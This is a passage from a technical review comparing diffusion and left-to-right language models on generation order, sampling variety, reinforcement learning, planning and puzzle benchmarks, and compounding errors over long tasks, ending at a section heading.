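Filling two tokens at every step lowered scores by 9 to 20 points. In the second row, the model fills tokens from the left until its confidence in one falls below a threshold. This barely lowered scores and generated text 1.4 to 3.5 times as fast as filling one token at a time. Parallel filling is therefore safe when the model's confidence shows which tokens are already settled. LLaDA2.1-Mini lost the fewest points when filling a fixed number of tokens per step, perhaps because it can revise tokens it has already filled.

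When a 100-billion-parameter LLaDA model fills in several tokens at once, they are mostly tokens that are safe to fill in together. Zhong and colleagues found that the most common groups were line breaks, punctuation, formatting symbols and stock phrases. For example, after the first line of a loop in a program, the line break and the indentation are both certain, so the model can fill them in at the same time.

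Across 58 benchmarks, diffusion models still did worse than left-to-right models of similar size, and those that came closest used small blocks. Zhong and colleagues blame parallel filling for most of the gap, and suggest letting the model edit its draft afterwards to repair the damage. Their bound doesn't fully support this diagnosis. OpenPangu-7B-Diffusion, one of their examples of a cautious design, uses blocks of four tokens but fills only one token per pass. At one token per pass the bound is zero for blocks of any size, so it can't explain why small blocks would help. The models also differ in how their developers trained them. (Parallel filling is also a suspect in the failures of diffusion models as agents, which a later section covers.)

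### One attempt and many

The third drawback appears even when a model fills one token at a time. *The Flexibility Trap* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of generating text with the same diffusion models. In free order, the model filled the blank it predicted with the highest confidence within each block of 32 tokens. In left-to-right order, it always filled the leftmost blank. Both used one pass per token, so parallel filling did not affect the comparison.

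They measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. With $n$ samples of which $c$ are correct, the estimate for one problem is

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

where the fraction is the chance that $k$ answers picked from the $n$ are all wrong. The measure rewards variety. A model that always solves the same half of the problems scores 50% however often it tries. A model that solves every problem half the time also scores 50% on one attempt, but 99.9% on ten.

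The table gives results for LLaDA-Instruct, an eight-billion-parameter model, as percentages, first for one attempt and then for 128. MATH-500 is a selection of 500 MATH problems, and HumanEval is a set of 164 programming tasks.

| Order | GSM8K | MATH-500 | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surest blank first | 78.6 / 97.0 | 30.4 / 71.4 | 40.7 / 67.1 | 40.5 / 67.1 |
| Random | 43.3 / 97.5 | 14.1 / 70.6 | 15.0 / 71.8 | 12.4 / 64.9 |
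| Left to right | 78.0 / 99.0 | 27.9 / 75.6 | 34.9 / 78.7 | 34.5 / 83.0 |

On all four tasks, free order did better on the first attempt, but left-to-right order gained more from repeated attempts and overtook it. The gap was widest on HumanEval. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the model solved 35 HumanEval problems (21.3%) only in left-to-right order and one (0.6%) only in free order. The other two diffusion models, Dream-Instruct and LLaDA 1.5, showed the same general pattern.

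Raising the sampling temperature adds variety by making a model choose unlikely tokens more often. This helped free order, but left-to-right order was still ahead when each used its best temperature. Ni and colleagues also varied the block size on HumanEval and found that pass@k fell steadily as larger blocks gave the model more freedom over the order.

### Why postponing a word removes a choice

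A model halfway through a mathematics problem could begin its next sentence with "Therefore" to draw a conclusion, "Since" to explain a step, or "Let" to introduce an unknown. Each word leads to a different solution. A left-to-right model has to choose one before it can continue, so repeated attempts can take different routes.

In free order, the model leaves a word blank when its prediction there is uncertain, even if that word could change the direction of the argument. It first fills in easier tokens further along, such as a number or the end of an equation. When it returns to the blank, the text after it may already read like a conclusion, so only "Therefore" fits and the word can no longer change the argument's direction.

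Ni and colleagues found that in free order, the model disproportionately delayed words such as "Therefore", "Thus" and "Since". Its uncertainty about these words when it filled them was much lower than in left-to-right order, although its average uncertainty over all tokens was about the same.

This evidence fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. With a perfect model, delaying "Therefore" would not reduce variety, because by the chain rule every generation order gives the same distribution over texts. Sampling the tokens later in the text would decide the direction of the argument. Variety disappears only if the model is also too sure of the tokens it fills early. *A Tale of Two Temperatures* (Olausson, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a program that could use either of two Python libraries. The model is unsure which library to import, but overconfident about the body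 of the program, which already commits it to one of them.

The way samplers measure confidence may add to the problem. Typically, the model draws a candidate token for every blank and keeps the candidates with the highest probability. It usually discards an unlikely candidate and draws again for that blank on the next pass. Unusual words therefore appear less often than the model's probabilities imply.

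### Training from left to right

Variety matters for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes its successful answers more likely. In GRPO, a common method, the model writes a group of answers to the same problem, here 16. Answer $i$, with reward $r_i$, gets the weight

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If all 16 answers fail, none is better than the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

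GRPO also needs the probability that the model gave to each answer. When the model generates from left to right, this probability is a product with one factor per token. When the model can fill blanks in any order, the exact probability is a sum over every possible order, so developers have to approximate it. Ni and colleagues avoid the problem by making the diffusion model generate from left to right during reinforcement learning. The model keeps its bidirectional attention, and after training it can again start with the blanks it is most confident about.

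After left-to-right training, LLaDA-Instruct scored 89.1% on GSM8K in free order, up from 78.6%. Three methods that keep free order during training scored 83.8% to 86.9% when Ni and colleagues ran them under matching conditions. On MATH-500, the model trained left to right scored 45.1%, and the other three methods scored 39.2% to 41.8%. The model trained left to right could still fill several tokens per pass, and its lead over the original model on MBPP grew from 10.6 points at one token per pass to 25.5 points at about five.

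Left-to-right training both changes the order and makes the probabilities exact. To separate the two effects, Ni and colleagues trained a model in one fixed random order, which also gives exact probabilities. It reached only 82.2% on GSM8K, so exact probabilities alone are not enough. But a random order suits text badly, so the test does not show how well a sensible free order would do. One free-order method, LLaDOU, scored 59.1% on HumanEval, compared with 49.4% for left-to-right training, although it adds a module to the model and its training differed in other ways.

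### What pass@k leaves out

A high pass@k is useful only if something can pick out the correct answer. Programmers can run tests, but someone with 128 answers to a mathematics problem needs another method. Olausson and colleagues tried taking the most common answer. With their own more varied sampler, this worked better than left-to-right order when they used little compute, but worse when they used a lot, because the answers were too scattered. When a separate model scored the answers instead, their sampler again did better than left-to-right order. With enough attempts, a model can also reach the right number by faulty reasoning, which pass@k counts as a success.

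Pass@k also doesn't measure the compute used per attempt, which is lower for a sampler that fills in several tokens per run of the network. On MATH-500, Olausson and colleagues' sampler needed about 4,000 runs to get above 70%, half as many as left-to-right order needed.

Ni and colleagues use pass@k mainly to predict how much a model can gain from reinforcement learning. They reason that such training mostly makes a model better at finding answers it could already reach. The evidence that pass@k predicts this gain in diffusion models is weak. Olausson and colleagues' sampler solved more problems than a standard one for the same computation, but the two often led to similar results after reinforcement learning.

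### Keeping most of the freedom

Two published replies to Ni and colleagues accept that filling the surest blank first can reduce variety, but reject the conclusion that diffusion models should give up free order. (*Locally Confident, Globally Stuck*, also from 2026, describes the same trade-off and proposes another sampler.)

Olausson and colleagues blame the rule of always filling the blank where the model is most confident. They instead let the model pick each position with a probability proportional to $c^{1/T}$, where $c$ is its confidence at that position and $T$ controls how random the choice is. This gives an uncertain word some chance of being filled before the surrounding text determines it. With $T=1$, pass@k came close to the left-to-right results on all four benchmarks for LLaDA and on three for Dream. The method didn't fully close the gap for two models converted from left-to-right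 ones. Olausson and colleagues suspect that these models had too little diffusion training to cope with a more random order.

In reinforcement learning with equal computing time, a parallel version of Ni and colleagues' sampler completed about twice as many training steps as left-to-right generation and produced models that were as good or better. But these runs used an approximation for the probabilities, so they don't test the exact method that Ni and colleagues propose.

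*Fork-dLLM* (Frković, Jazbec and Naesseth, 2026) keeps free order when the model's confidence is above a threshold at one or more blanks, and fills all of those at once. Otherwise, it fills the leftmost blank. With the usual confidence-based sampler, steps where no blank passed the threshold produced about an eighth of the tokens but accounted for nearly half of the total uncertainty. The method matched the pass@k of left-to-right order with a third to a half as many runs of the network.

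Frković and colleagues also found that the usual confidence-based sampler came surprisingly close to the performance of left-to-right order once they tuned its threshold and temperature together. Free generation order therefore seems to hurt performance less than the original comparison suggested. They chose the settings on HumanEval, which inflates the results there, but used the same settings for the other three benchmarks.

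The two replies differ on whether left-to-right order is special. According to Olausson and colleagues, any rule that fills an uncertain word early enough should preserve variety. But when Frković and colleagues replaced the leftmost blank at uncertain steps with a random blank, or with the one the model was least sure of, results on HumanEval got worse. Filling an uncertain word well seems to require having the text before it without being constrained by the text after it, and the leftmost blank meets both conditions.

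The two ways of handling doubtful steps differed more in reinforcement learning. Frković and colleagues trained LLaDA on GSM8K with samplers that had similar pass@k. When the model filled the blank it was most confident about at doubtful steps, training collapsed after roughly 220 or 350 steps, depending on the settings. Training stayed stable when it filled the leftmost blank instead, and its best accuracy was comparable to that of Ni and colleagues' model, with an eighth of the computing time. This is good evidence that only a few uncertain tokens need to be filled left to right during training, though it comes from one model and a single training setup.

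### The order that large models choose

Large diffusion models use much less of their freedom over generation order than they could. As the first section mentioned, the 100-billion-parameter LLaDA model's rank correlation with reading order was above 0.8 within blocks on mathematics, reasoning and code. If the model fills one token at a time, a correlation of 0.8 means it fills the later token first in one out of ten pairs within a block.

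Zhong and colleagues found that the model departed from reading order mostly at boundaries, such as paragraph breaks or the point where the reasoning ends and the final answer begins. The correlation also dropped in the last block of every kind of task, because the model placed the end-of-text marker early and then filled in the words before it. In answers to knowledge questions, the model tended to write the main structure of a sentence first and add modifiers later.

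The correlation was lower on language understanding and agent tasks, but the model may not have filled tokens out of order more often there. Two tokens filled in the same pass count as neither in order nor reversed, so parallel filling alone lowers the correlation. A model that fills a block of 32 tokens strictly from left to right, eight at a time, has a correlation of only 0.77. On agent tasks the model filled many tokens per pass, so its order may have been closer to left-to-right than the correlation suggests.

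Hou and Kwok removed this complication by allowing only one token per pass. On HumanEval, SDAR 8B, a block diffusion model, and LLaDA 8B, which was trained on full sequences, each filled the blank with the most confident prediction first. In exact reading order, a model would fill position 10 of a block at step 10. SDAR was within two positions of reading order 75% of the time, and LLaDA was 70% of the time.

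A model that generates text mostly from left to right can still show the loss of variety that Ni and colleagues found, because the few words it postpones may be the ones that determine the direction of an argument.

Models that already mostly follow reading order can still perform differently when forced to follow it completely. This constraint lowered LLaDA 8B's single-attempt score on HumanEval by 4.2 points. But it helped all three block diffusion models that Hou and Kwok tested, compared with first filling the blank where the model's prediction was most confident. Average scores over six benchmarks rose from 62.5% to 66.8% for Fast-dLLM v2, from 70.8% to 73.6% for SDAR and from 80.4% to 84.5% for LLaDA2.1-Mini.

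Hou and Kwok give two reasons why block models do better in reading order. Training on blocks, like left-to-right training, always shows the model all the text before the current block and none after it. Developers also usually build block models by converting left-to-right ones. The second reason is probably more important, because random masking rarely reproduces left-to-right context within a block. In a block of 32 tokens, the probability of getting exactly that context is about 3% for the first position and about 10⁻¹¹ for one in the middle. The left-to-right model Qwen2.5 7B had trained on 18 trillion tokens before its conversion into Fast-dLLM v2, which took only one billion more.

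## Reasoning before the answer

The experiments described so far required most of the left-to-right models to begin with the answer. In ordinary use, a left-to-right model can first write out its reasoning, in whatever order suits the problem, and then give the answer. This intermediate text is called a chain of thought, and developers now train "reasoning models" to write a long one before answering.

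Reasoning before the answer is the strongest argument against the claim that left-to-right generation limits planning. The model still commits to each token before generating the next, but it can work through the parts of the answer in a different order from the one in which it presents them.

### Tracing the path first

Take the path-star arm 7-4-1-8-2 again, with 2 as the goal. A model that can reason before it gives the path might write:

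`2 comes from 8, 8 comes from 1, 1 comes from 4, 4 comes from 7. Path: 7 4 1 8 2`

Each reasoning step takes one lookup in the edge list, because the model has just written the node it needs to look up. The model can then write the path without searching, by copying those nodes in reverse order. Training on reversed paths made the task easy for the same reason, but here the answer keeps its normal order. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis taught models to write these backward steps, which is how those models solved much longer arms than GPT-5.4 could trace without writing anything down.

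Large models seem to do something similar without special training. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) points out that Blocksworld has the same structure as the path-star task, with the table as the centre and each tower of blocks as an arm. The prompt lists which block is on which in scrambled order, and only the top block of a tower can move.

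In one of their problems, Gemini 3 Pro had to put block b3 on block b16. Seven blocks were stacked on b3, so the first move, taking b37 off b14, depended on a chain of seven facts. According to the summary of the model's reasoning, which is all Google releases, the model started with b34, the block directly on b3, and worked upwards. It then listed the seven blocks from the top down, the order in which it had to move them.

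### What the written steps add

A transformer runs the same number of layers for every token, so a model that answers immediately can do only a fixed number of operations in sequence before it starts its answer. Each written token adds another pass through the network, which can build on the result of the previous one. Gemini 3 Pro used about 47 reasoning tokens for each step of the shortest possible plan, a ratio that was about the same for every type of problem Bohnet and colleagues tried. At that rate, the 22-step plan for b3 and b16 would need roughly 1,000 reasoning tokens.

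The text also stores intermediate results. Once the model has written that 1 comes from 4, it doesn't have to work that out again. Storage matters even more when a task takes several turns. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the benchmark's puzzle games under the official setup. Its score tripled when OpenAI kept the model's reasoning between turns and turned on compaction, which shortens the earlier text when it gets too long. OpenAI changed both settings together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

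Finally, a model can write down an attempt in its reasoning and abandon it. In the 4×4 Sudoku from the section on constraint puzzles, a model that guesses 3 for the first cell gets stuck at the third cell. If it made the guess in its reasoning, it can write that 3 leads to a contradiction and try 1, whereas the same guess in its answer makes the answer wrong.

### What they leave unsolved

When a model abandons a guess while reasoning, the guess stays in its input. To recover, the model has to detect the mistake, write a correction and then rely on the correction rather than the original guess.

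Earlier text can also make a model keep returning to an unproductive idea. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) gives an example based on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three rods, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The task was to move 18 disks so that the number of moves for each disk followed the Fibonacci sequence. This is impossible because every disk except the largest has to move at least twice, and the sequence starts with two 1s. The model began sensibly but then kept returning to the same interpretation of the question in almost the same words.

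A search can also be too long to finish. In principle, a model could solve any satisfiability problem by writing out every combination of values and checking each one, but with 50 variables there are about 10¹⁵ combinations. The hardest formulas therefore remain a barrier for models of every generation order, even with written reasoning.

### Training on searches that go wrong

Most text shows finished work and leaves out the failed attempts, so a model trained on it gets little practice at searching. *Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) was an early demonstration that a model can learn to search from examples that include mistakes and backtracking.

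The study used Countdown problems with four numbers. In one, the goal is to make 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44 using arithmetic. A direct solution is 74 + 24 = 98, 36 + 44 = 80 and 98 − 80 = 18. A model that writes only this solution has to choose 74 + 24 before it has worked out either of the later steps.

In a written search for the same problem, the first operation no longer has to be right, because the search can try others. It lists five possible first operations and five continuations of each. After these 30 intermediate results, it returns to one of the earliest, 74 − 44 = 30 followed by 36 − 24 = 12, and finds that 30 − 12 = 18.

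Gandhi and colleagues used 12 simple search strategies to produce 500,000 such searches, only 57% of which reached the target. They trained one ordinary left-to-right model with 250 million parameters on the searches and another on correct solutions alone. The model trained on searches solved 51.27% of new problems, while the one trained on correct solutions solved 25.73%, although the first had trained on 285,000 correct solutions and the second on 500,000.

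The comparison doesn't show how much of this gain came from learning to recover from mistakes. The search model also wrote far more text for each problem, which gave it more computation and more chances to find the solution.

Further training on its own successful searches raised the model's accuracy by about five points, and a form of reinforcement learning raised it by about six. The improved models also solved around 4% of a set of problems that none of the 12 strategies could solve, so they had learned to do more than copy the searches in their training data.

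Gandhi and colleagues limited their searches to four numbers because a search with five could take 60,000 tokens and the model could handle only 4,096. According to *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024), they also used rules of thumb to keep the searches short, which made success less likely.

### When the answer has to come first

Some formats require the answer at the top, such as a report that opens with its conclusion or a data record with a fixed order of fields. *Thinking Out of Order* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested how this requirement affects left-to-right and diffusion models by giving each model the same problems twice, asking once for the reasoning first and once for the answer first.

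Besides GSM8K and MATH-500, the researchers used 1,000 problems of their own. In each one, the model must find a few numbers in about 1,000 tokens of irrelevant text and use them to compute a formula. The formulas have four levels of difficulty, from X + Y + Z to (X − Y × Z) × W, so they could vary how hard the arithmetic was without changing how hard the numbers were to find. The diffusion models filled in one token per pass, which rules out errors from filling in several at once. The table gives accuracy in percent on these problems.

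| Model and order of filling | Reasoning first | Answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, left to right | 91.8 | 29.4 |
| LLaDA 8B, surest token first | 69.0 | 57.3 |
| LLaDA 8B, largest margin first | 74.7 | 60.0 |
| LLaDA 8B, random | 60.1 | 51.1 |
| LLaDA 8B, left to right | 64.0 | 47.2 |

When asked for the answer first, Qwen lost 68% of its accuracy and LLaDA, with its usual sampler, lost 17%. (The paper's abstract gives the drop for diffusion models as 14% or less, which doesn't match these scores.) The contrast was greater on GSM8K, where Qwen lost 67 points and LLaDA lost two.

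Yu and colleagues explain that LLaDA usually has lower confidence in the answer than in the reasoning, so its sampler fills in the answer later. The timing supports this only in part. LLaDA completed the answer after an average of 10 of 256 passes for X + Y + Z, and 13 for X + Y − Z. These two levels make up 63% of the problems, and in them the model completed the answer almost as early as when it had to generate from left to right. At the hardest level, it completed the answer after 203 passes but got only one of 109 problems right. Any benefit from delaying the answer on this benchmark must therefore have come mainly from the third level, (X + Y) × Z, where the answer was complete after 63 passes.

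The last row also suggests that generation order is only part of the explanation. Even when LLaDA filled in its answer from left to right, it scored almost 18 points higher than Qwen. Perhaps masked training gives a model more practice at predicting an answer whose supporting steps are still blank.

The advantage weakened under several conditions:

- **The answer looks as easy as the reasoning.** For X + Y − Z, the model was about as sure of the result as of the numbers it had to find, and it often committed too soon. Accuracy stopped improving at around 55% after 20 passes. For (X + Y) × Z it kept rising, from about 25% to 35%.
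- **The output is long.** With room for 64 tokens, LLaDA's internal predictions contained nearly all the hidden numbers within 11 passes at every level. With room for 256 it needed up to 87 passes, and its accuracy improved less afterwards. Hard problems need long reasoning, so this limit applies where the advantage would be most useful.
- **The diffusion model started as a left-to-right one.** Dream lost 46 points on GSM8K.

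Yu and colleagues also let LLaDA treat the whole output as one block, a freedom that models with small blocks don't have.

Qwen still has the best score in the table when it writes the reasoning first. Anyone who needs the answer at the top can let a left-to-right model reason first and then rearrange the text. Reasoning models already write their chain of thought before the visible answer. The diffusion models' advantage therefore matters mainly when there is no time or compute for separate reasoning.

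### The failures of 2023 to 2025

In 2023, Valmeekam and colleagues introduced PlanBench, a set of planning problems. The models of the time did so badly on it that the researchers doubted whether language models could plan at all. PlanBench's Blocksworld tasks are small, with at most five blocks and solutions that need no more than 16 steps, according to *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025).

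The best-known criticism of reasoning models is Apple's "The Illusion of Thinking" (June 2025), which reported that accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi and similar puzzles fell to zero beyond a certain size. On the Tower of Hanoi, this happened even when the prompt explained how to solve it. Alex Lawsen replied that the longest solutions didn't fit within the models' output limits and that some of the other puzzles had no solution. Lawsen also found that models could write a program to print the Tower of Hanoi moves, which shows that they knew the procedure but not that they could carry it out themselves.

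*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) offers a better explanation of the Hanoi result. Models had to write the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle with the disks labelled in random order, so that they couldn't recite a memorized solution. Accuracy collapsed again as the number of moves grew, but the decline fitted a formula in which small random errors add up. The full solution takes 1,023 moves, so a model that got each move right 99.9% of the time would complete the puzzle without an error only 36% of the time. The collapse is therefore mostly a failure of execution. It provides little evidence about planning, because the Tower of Hanoi has a known procedure that requires no search.

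### Where reasoning models stand on planning

Some recent reasoning models can solve most PlanBench problems. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% without outside help on four PlanBench problem sets, including versions that disguise the names of objects and actions. GPT-5.4 did much worse by itself, but it solved every problem in three of the four sets when it used the paper's system for writing problems in a formal planning language.

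Corrêa and colleagues used much harder problems. They generated 360 new tasks in eight areas from a 2023 competition for planning programs, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. A second version of the tasks replaced all the meaningful names with random strings. The table gives the number of tasks solved. It includes two conventional planners, Scorpion Maidu and LAMA, which had 30 minutes per task.

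| Solver | Normal names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

These results overturn the earlier conclusion, though some papers still repeat it. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026), for example, says that models consistently fail on Blocksworld beyond a few blocks even with a chain of thought, and cites studies from 2023 and 2024. Corrêa and colleagues suggest that training for reasoning explains the improvement from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5. One valid plan that GPT-5 found had 1,729 steps, more than the full solution to the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi.

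Gemini's lead varied by area. It beat all three conventional planners in the study in four areas and lost to at least one in the other four. It did best where the same pattern of actions repeats. It did worse in Sokoban, where the player can push boxes but not pull them, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and rebuilt the towers from scratch, which always works and takes very little lookahead.

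Bohnet and colleagues tested whether such plans are also as short as possible. They report that Gemini 3 Pro matched the shortest possible plan even with more than 100 blocks to collect, while LAMA began to struggle at about 25. Overall, however, Gemini produced a valid plan for about 58% of these problems and an optimal one for only 21%, so most of its valid plans were longer than necessary. When each tower contained two of the required blocks instead of one, the model could no longer treat the towers separately, and the share of optimal plans fell to 10%. Failures were most common on problems where the model had written the most reasoning, which suggests that it sometimes ran out of space to reason.

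### Constraint puzzles

The clearest evidence that reasoning itself makes the difference comes from a test in *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026) that varied only how much GPT-5.2 reasoned. The model had to list moves that would solve each of 300 logic puzzles of 20 kinds, including Sudoku.

| Reasoning effort | Puzzles solved (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.33 |
| Low | 2.3 |
| Medium | 9.3 |
| High | 20.7 |
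| Highest | 27.0 |

The model could list its moves in any order, so it could have started with the easiest cells, as left-to-right models do after training on a solver's steps. Without reasoning, however, it solved only one puzzle. Being able to answer in any order helps a model little if it hasn't worked out a good one.

At the highest setting, 35% of the requests failed after running for one to four hours, before the model gave an answer. Waugh attributes this to a time limit on the server. About 42% of the answers returned were correct, so the score of 27.0% partly reflects interruptions from outside the model.

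Sudoku-Bench is a harder test because many of its puzzles add unfamiliar rules to the usual ones. When Seely, Imajuku and colleagues introduced it in *Sudoku-Bench* (2025), the best models solved fewer than 15% of the puzzles without tools. In a typical failure described by Sakana AI (2025), the company behind the benchmark, a model placed digits that each looked consistent, reached a contradiction late in the puzzle, and then submitted an almost complete grid or declared the puzzle faulty. The models could write out a search, but they didn't go back far enough to find the wrong step.

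GPT-5 later raised the overall score to 33%, according to the newsletter Generative AI Art. Another newsletter, The Aggregate Digest, reported that GPT-5 still led on the full-size 9×9 puzzles in March 2026, with 25.7%. OpenAI has released several stronger models since, so the best models can now do better than these scores.

### Reasoning, feedback and solvers

The constraint puzzle scores given so far all come from written reasoning alone. Many higher scores come from systems in which a program does part of the work.

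The lightest form of help is a way to check for mistakes. In a second version of Waugh's test, the model could make moves on a board, check whether the position broke any rules, and start again. It still had to choose every move, but it no longer had to find all its own mistakes. With the board, GPT-5.2 at the highest setting solved 56.0% of 84 puzzles, compared with 20.2% of the same puzzles without it.

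With answer-set programming, a language model can leave the search to a conventional solver. The model translates a Sudoku puzzle's rules into a formal language, and the solver finds a grid that satisfies them. Wizwand's leaderboard *Constraint Satisfaction on SudokuBench* compares models working alone with the same models using this approach.

| Model | Alone | With a solver |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 74.7 |
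| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.3 | 70.0 |
| o4-mini | 15.0 | 67.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.0 | 21.7 |

The solver did the searching for the results in the second column, so they aren't evidence that the models can search. Generation order also matters much less here, because the solver can fill in the cells in any order. But the solver couldn't make up for a poor translation of the rules. DeepSeek-V3, the only one of the four that isn't a reasoning model, still failed on most of the puzzles.

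## Errors and recovery over long tasks

A chain of thought lets a left-to-right model work out its answer before giving it, but every extra step is another chance to make a mistake. Yann LeCun has argued that this makes left-to-right models unreliable on long outputs.

### The compounding-error argument

Suppose that each step of a run fails with probability $e$, and that a single failure ruins the run. A run of $L$ steps then succeeds with probability

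$$(1-e)^L.$$

If each step has an independent 1% chance of error, the chance of completing 200 steps without an error is about 13%. In a 2023 debate, LeCun argued that errors compound this way across tokens. The Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces a post in which he added that training can reduce the error rate but can't eliminate the problem, and that solving it would mean giving up autoregressive generation.

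The formula makes four assumptions:

- The error rate is the same at every step.
- Errors are independent, so one mistake doesn't make the next more likely.
- Only one output is correct. (This is how Bachmann and Nagarajan write the argument. LeCun's version allows many correct answers and counts a token as an error if it leads away from all of them.)
- The model never recovers from an error.

LeCun called independence "a very strong assumption" in an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). The last assumption matters even more. If the model repairs 90% of its errors before they do harm, the effective error rate falls to 0.1% and success over 200 steps rises to about 82%. Success still decays exponentially, though, and is back down to about 14% at 2,000 steps.

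The decay can also stop altogether. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, proposes a model in which a run can leave the right track and return to it later. If $r$ is the probability of returning at each step, the probability of being on track after $L$ steps is

$$\frac{r}{e+r}+\frac{e}{e+r}(1-e-r)^L.$$

With $r=0$, this is LeCun's formula. With $e=0.01$ and $r=0.09$, it levels off at 90% as the run gets longer. Miranda accepts LeCun's algebra and asks which of the two curves describes real systems, especially those that use a program to check their work.

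LeCun's formula does not depend on the order of the steps. A plain masked diffusion model never changes a position once it is filled, so if it makes errors at the same rate, its chance of a correct output decays in the same way. Switching away from left-to-right generation helps only if the new model makes fewer errors or repairs more of them.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object to the constant error rate instead. They argue that only $k$ of the $n$ tokens in a text, perhaps 5% to 10%, carry most of the risk:

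$$P(\text{correct})\approx(1-e_{\text{key}})^k(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

Concentrating the risk of error on fewer tokens doesn't by itself make a text more likely to be correct. If 200 tokens have an average error rate of 1%, but all the risk falls on 18 of them, each of the 18 has an error rate of about 11%. The text is then correct 12% of the time, slightly less often than if the risk were spread evenly. The argument works only if $k$, the number of risky tokens, grows more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues give reasons to expect this, but they acknowledge that nobody has measured all the quantities in their formula on one benchmark.

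### Slips and bad first steps

Bachmann and Nagarajan distinguish failures of execution from failures of learning, and in agents the two need different repairs. Suppose an agent has to move an online shop to a new server. The agent should pause orders before copying the database, because any order that arrives during the copying could be missing from the new server.

An agent that knows how to do a task might still mistype a file name at step 60. When the command fails, the agent reads the error message and tries again. If the agent doesn't notice the mistake, an outside program can test the result and send it back to the agent to fix. On another attempt, the agent would probably make its mistakes elsewhere or make none.

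An agent that never learned to stop the orders first could carry out every later command correctly and still fail. It would see no error message, and a second attempt would probably start the same way. Telling it the right first step would fix the whole run, just as models that failed the path-star task could finish the path once they were given the first node.

Retrying can still help in the second case if something can check the finished path. A model that picks one of two arms at random will then find the right one in two attempts on average, but each further choice of this kind multiplies the number of combinations to try.

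Results from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, suggest that many failures of real agents are not random slips. METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every attempt had been an independent coin toss, the model would have failed all six on only one task in 64. Retrying should help most with the mixed third. The model may have consistently failed some tasks because it lacked some knowledge or skill, not necessarily because it took a bad first step.

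### Errors that lead to more errors

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tests execution alone, using a task that doesn't require the model to plan or to recall anything from training. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps common words to numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

Nearly all the models tested were almost perfect on the first turn. But when answering without reasoning, even the best model in the main experiment, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on.

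To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the earlier answers in the conversation so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect, but smaller models still did worse than on the first turn, so length alone lowered their accuracy. All these models, including the largest, did worse as the share of errors in the history rose. The score measured only whether the model added the new number correctly to its previous total, so earlier mistakes in the total didn't count against it.

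Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They argue that pretraining teaches a model to continue a text in keeping with what came before, so a history full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely. Teacher forcing may contribute, since it gives the model no practice at continuing after its own errors.

Reasoning removed the effect of earlier errors. Qwen3 models in thinking mode were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Reinforcement learning may have made them less likely to continue a pattern of errors. Another possible explanation is that their input left out their reasoning from earlier turns, and their new reasoning didn't refer to their earlier answers. This second explanation is consistent with the finding that a model without thinking did better when its input included only the most recent turns. Limiting the input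 this way works for a running total, but not for a task that depends on something from much earlier. Asking models to check their previous totals was less effective. The checks used up the available context, and the thinking models sometimes made new arithmetic errors during them.

Reasoning also let models do far more in one turn. Without it, even DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, couldn't reliably add more than six numbers. Among models using reasoning, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors were independent and any single error made the final answer wrong, GPT-5's score would mean about one error per 10,000 additions.

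For an error rate that is constant, Sinha and colleagues also work out how long a run can get before success falls to a level $s$. If $p$ is the accuracy per step, the length is

$$H_s=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

A model with 99% accuracy per step has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps correctly. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing 693. The compounding argument therefore gives a reason for optimism, because an improvement that looks negligible on a short test can make a model useful for tasks ten times as long.

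Abilities don't all degrade equally over long runs, so a single error rate $e$ hides differences between them. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) measured three parts of a repetitive task separately: recognizing records seen before, processing the current one, and keeping a count. As runs got longer, errors in recognizing old records increased, while the count stayed perfect. But when irrelevant text appeared before each step, the count failed in every run.

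### How long a task agents can complete

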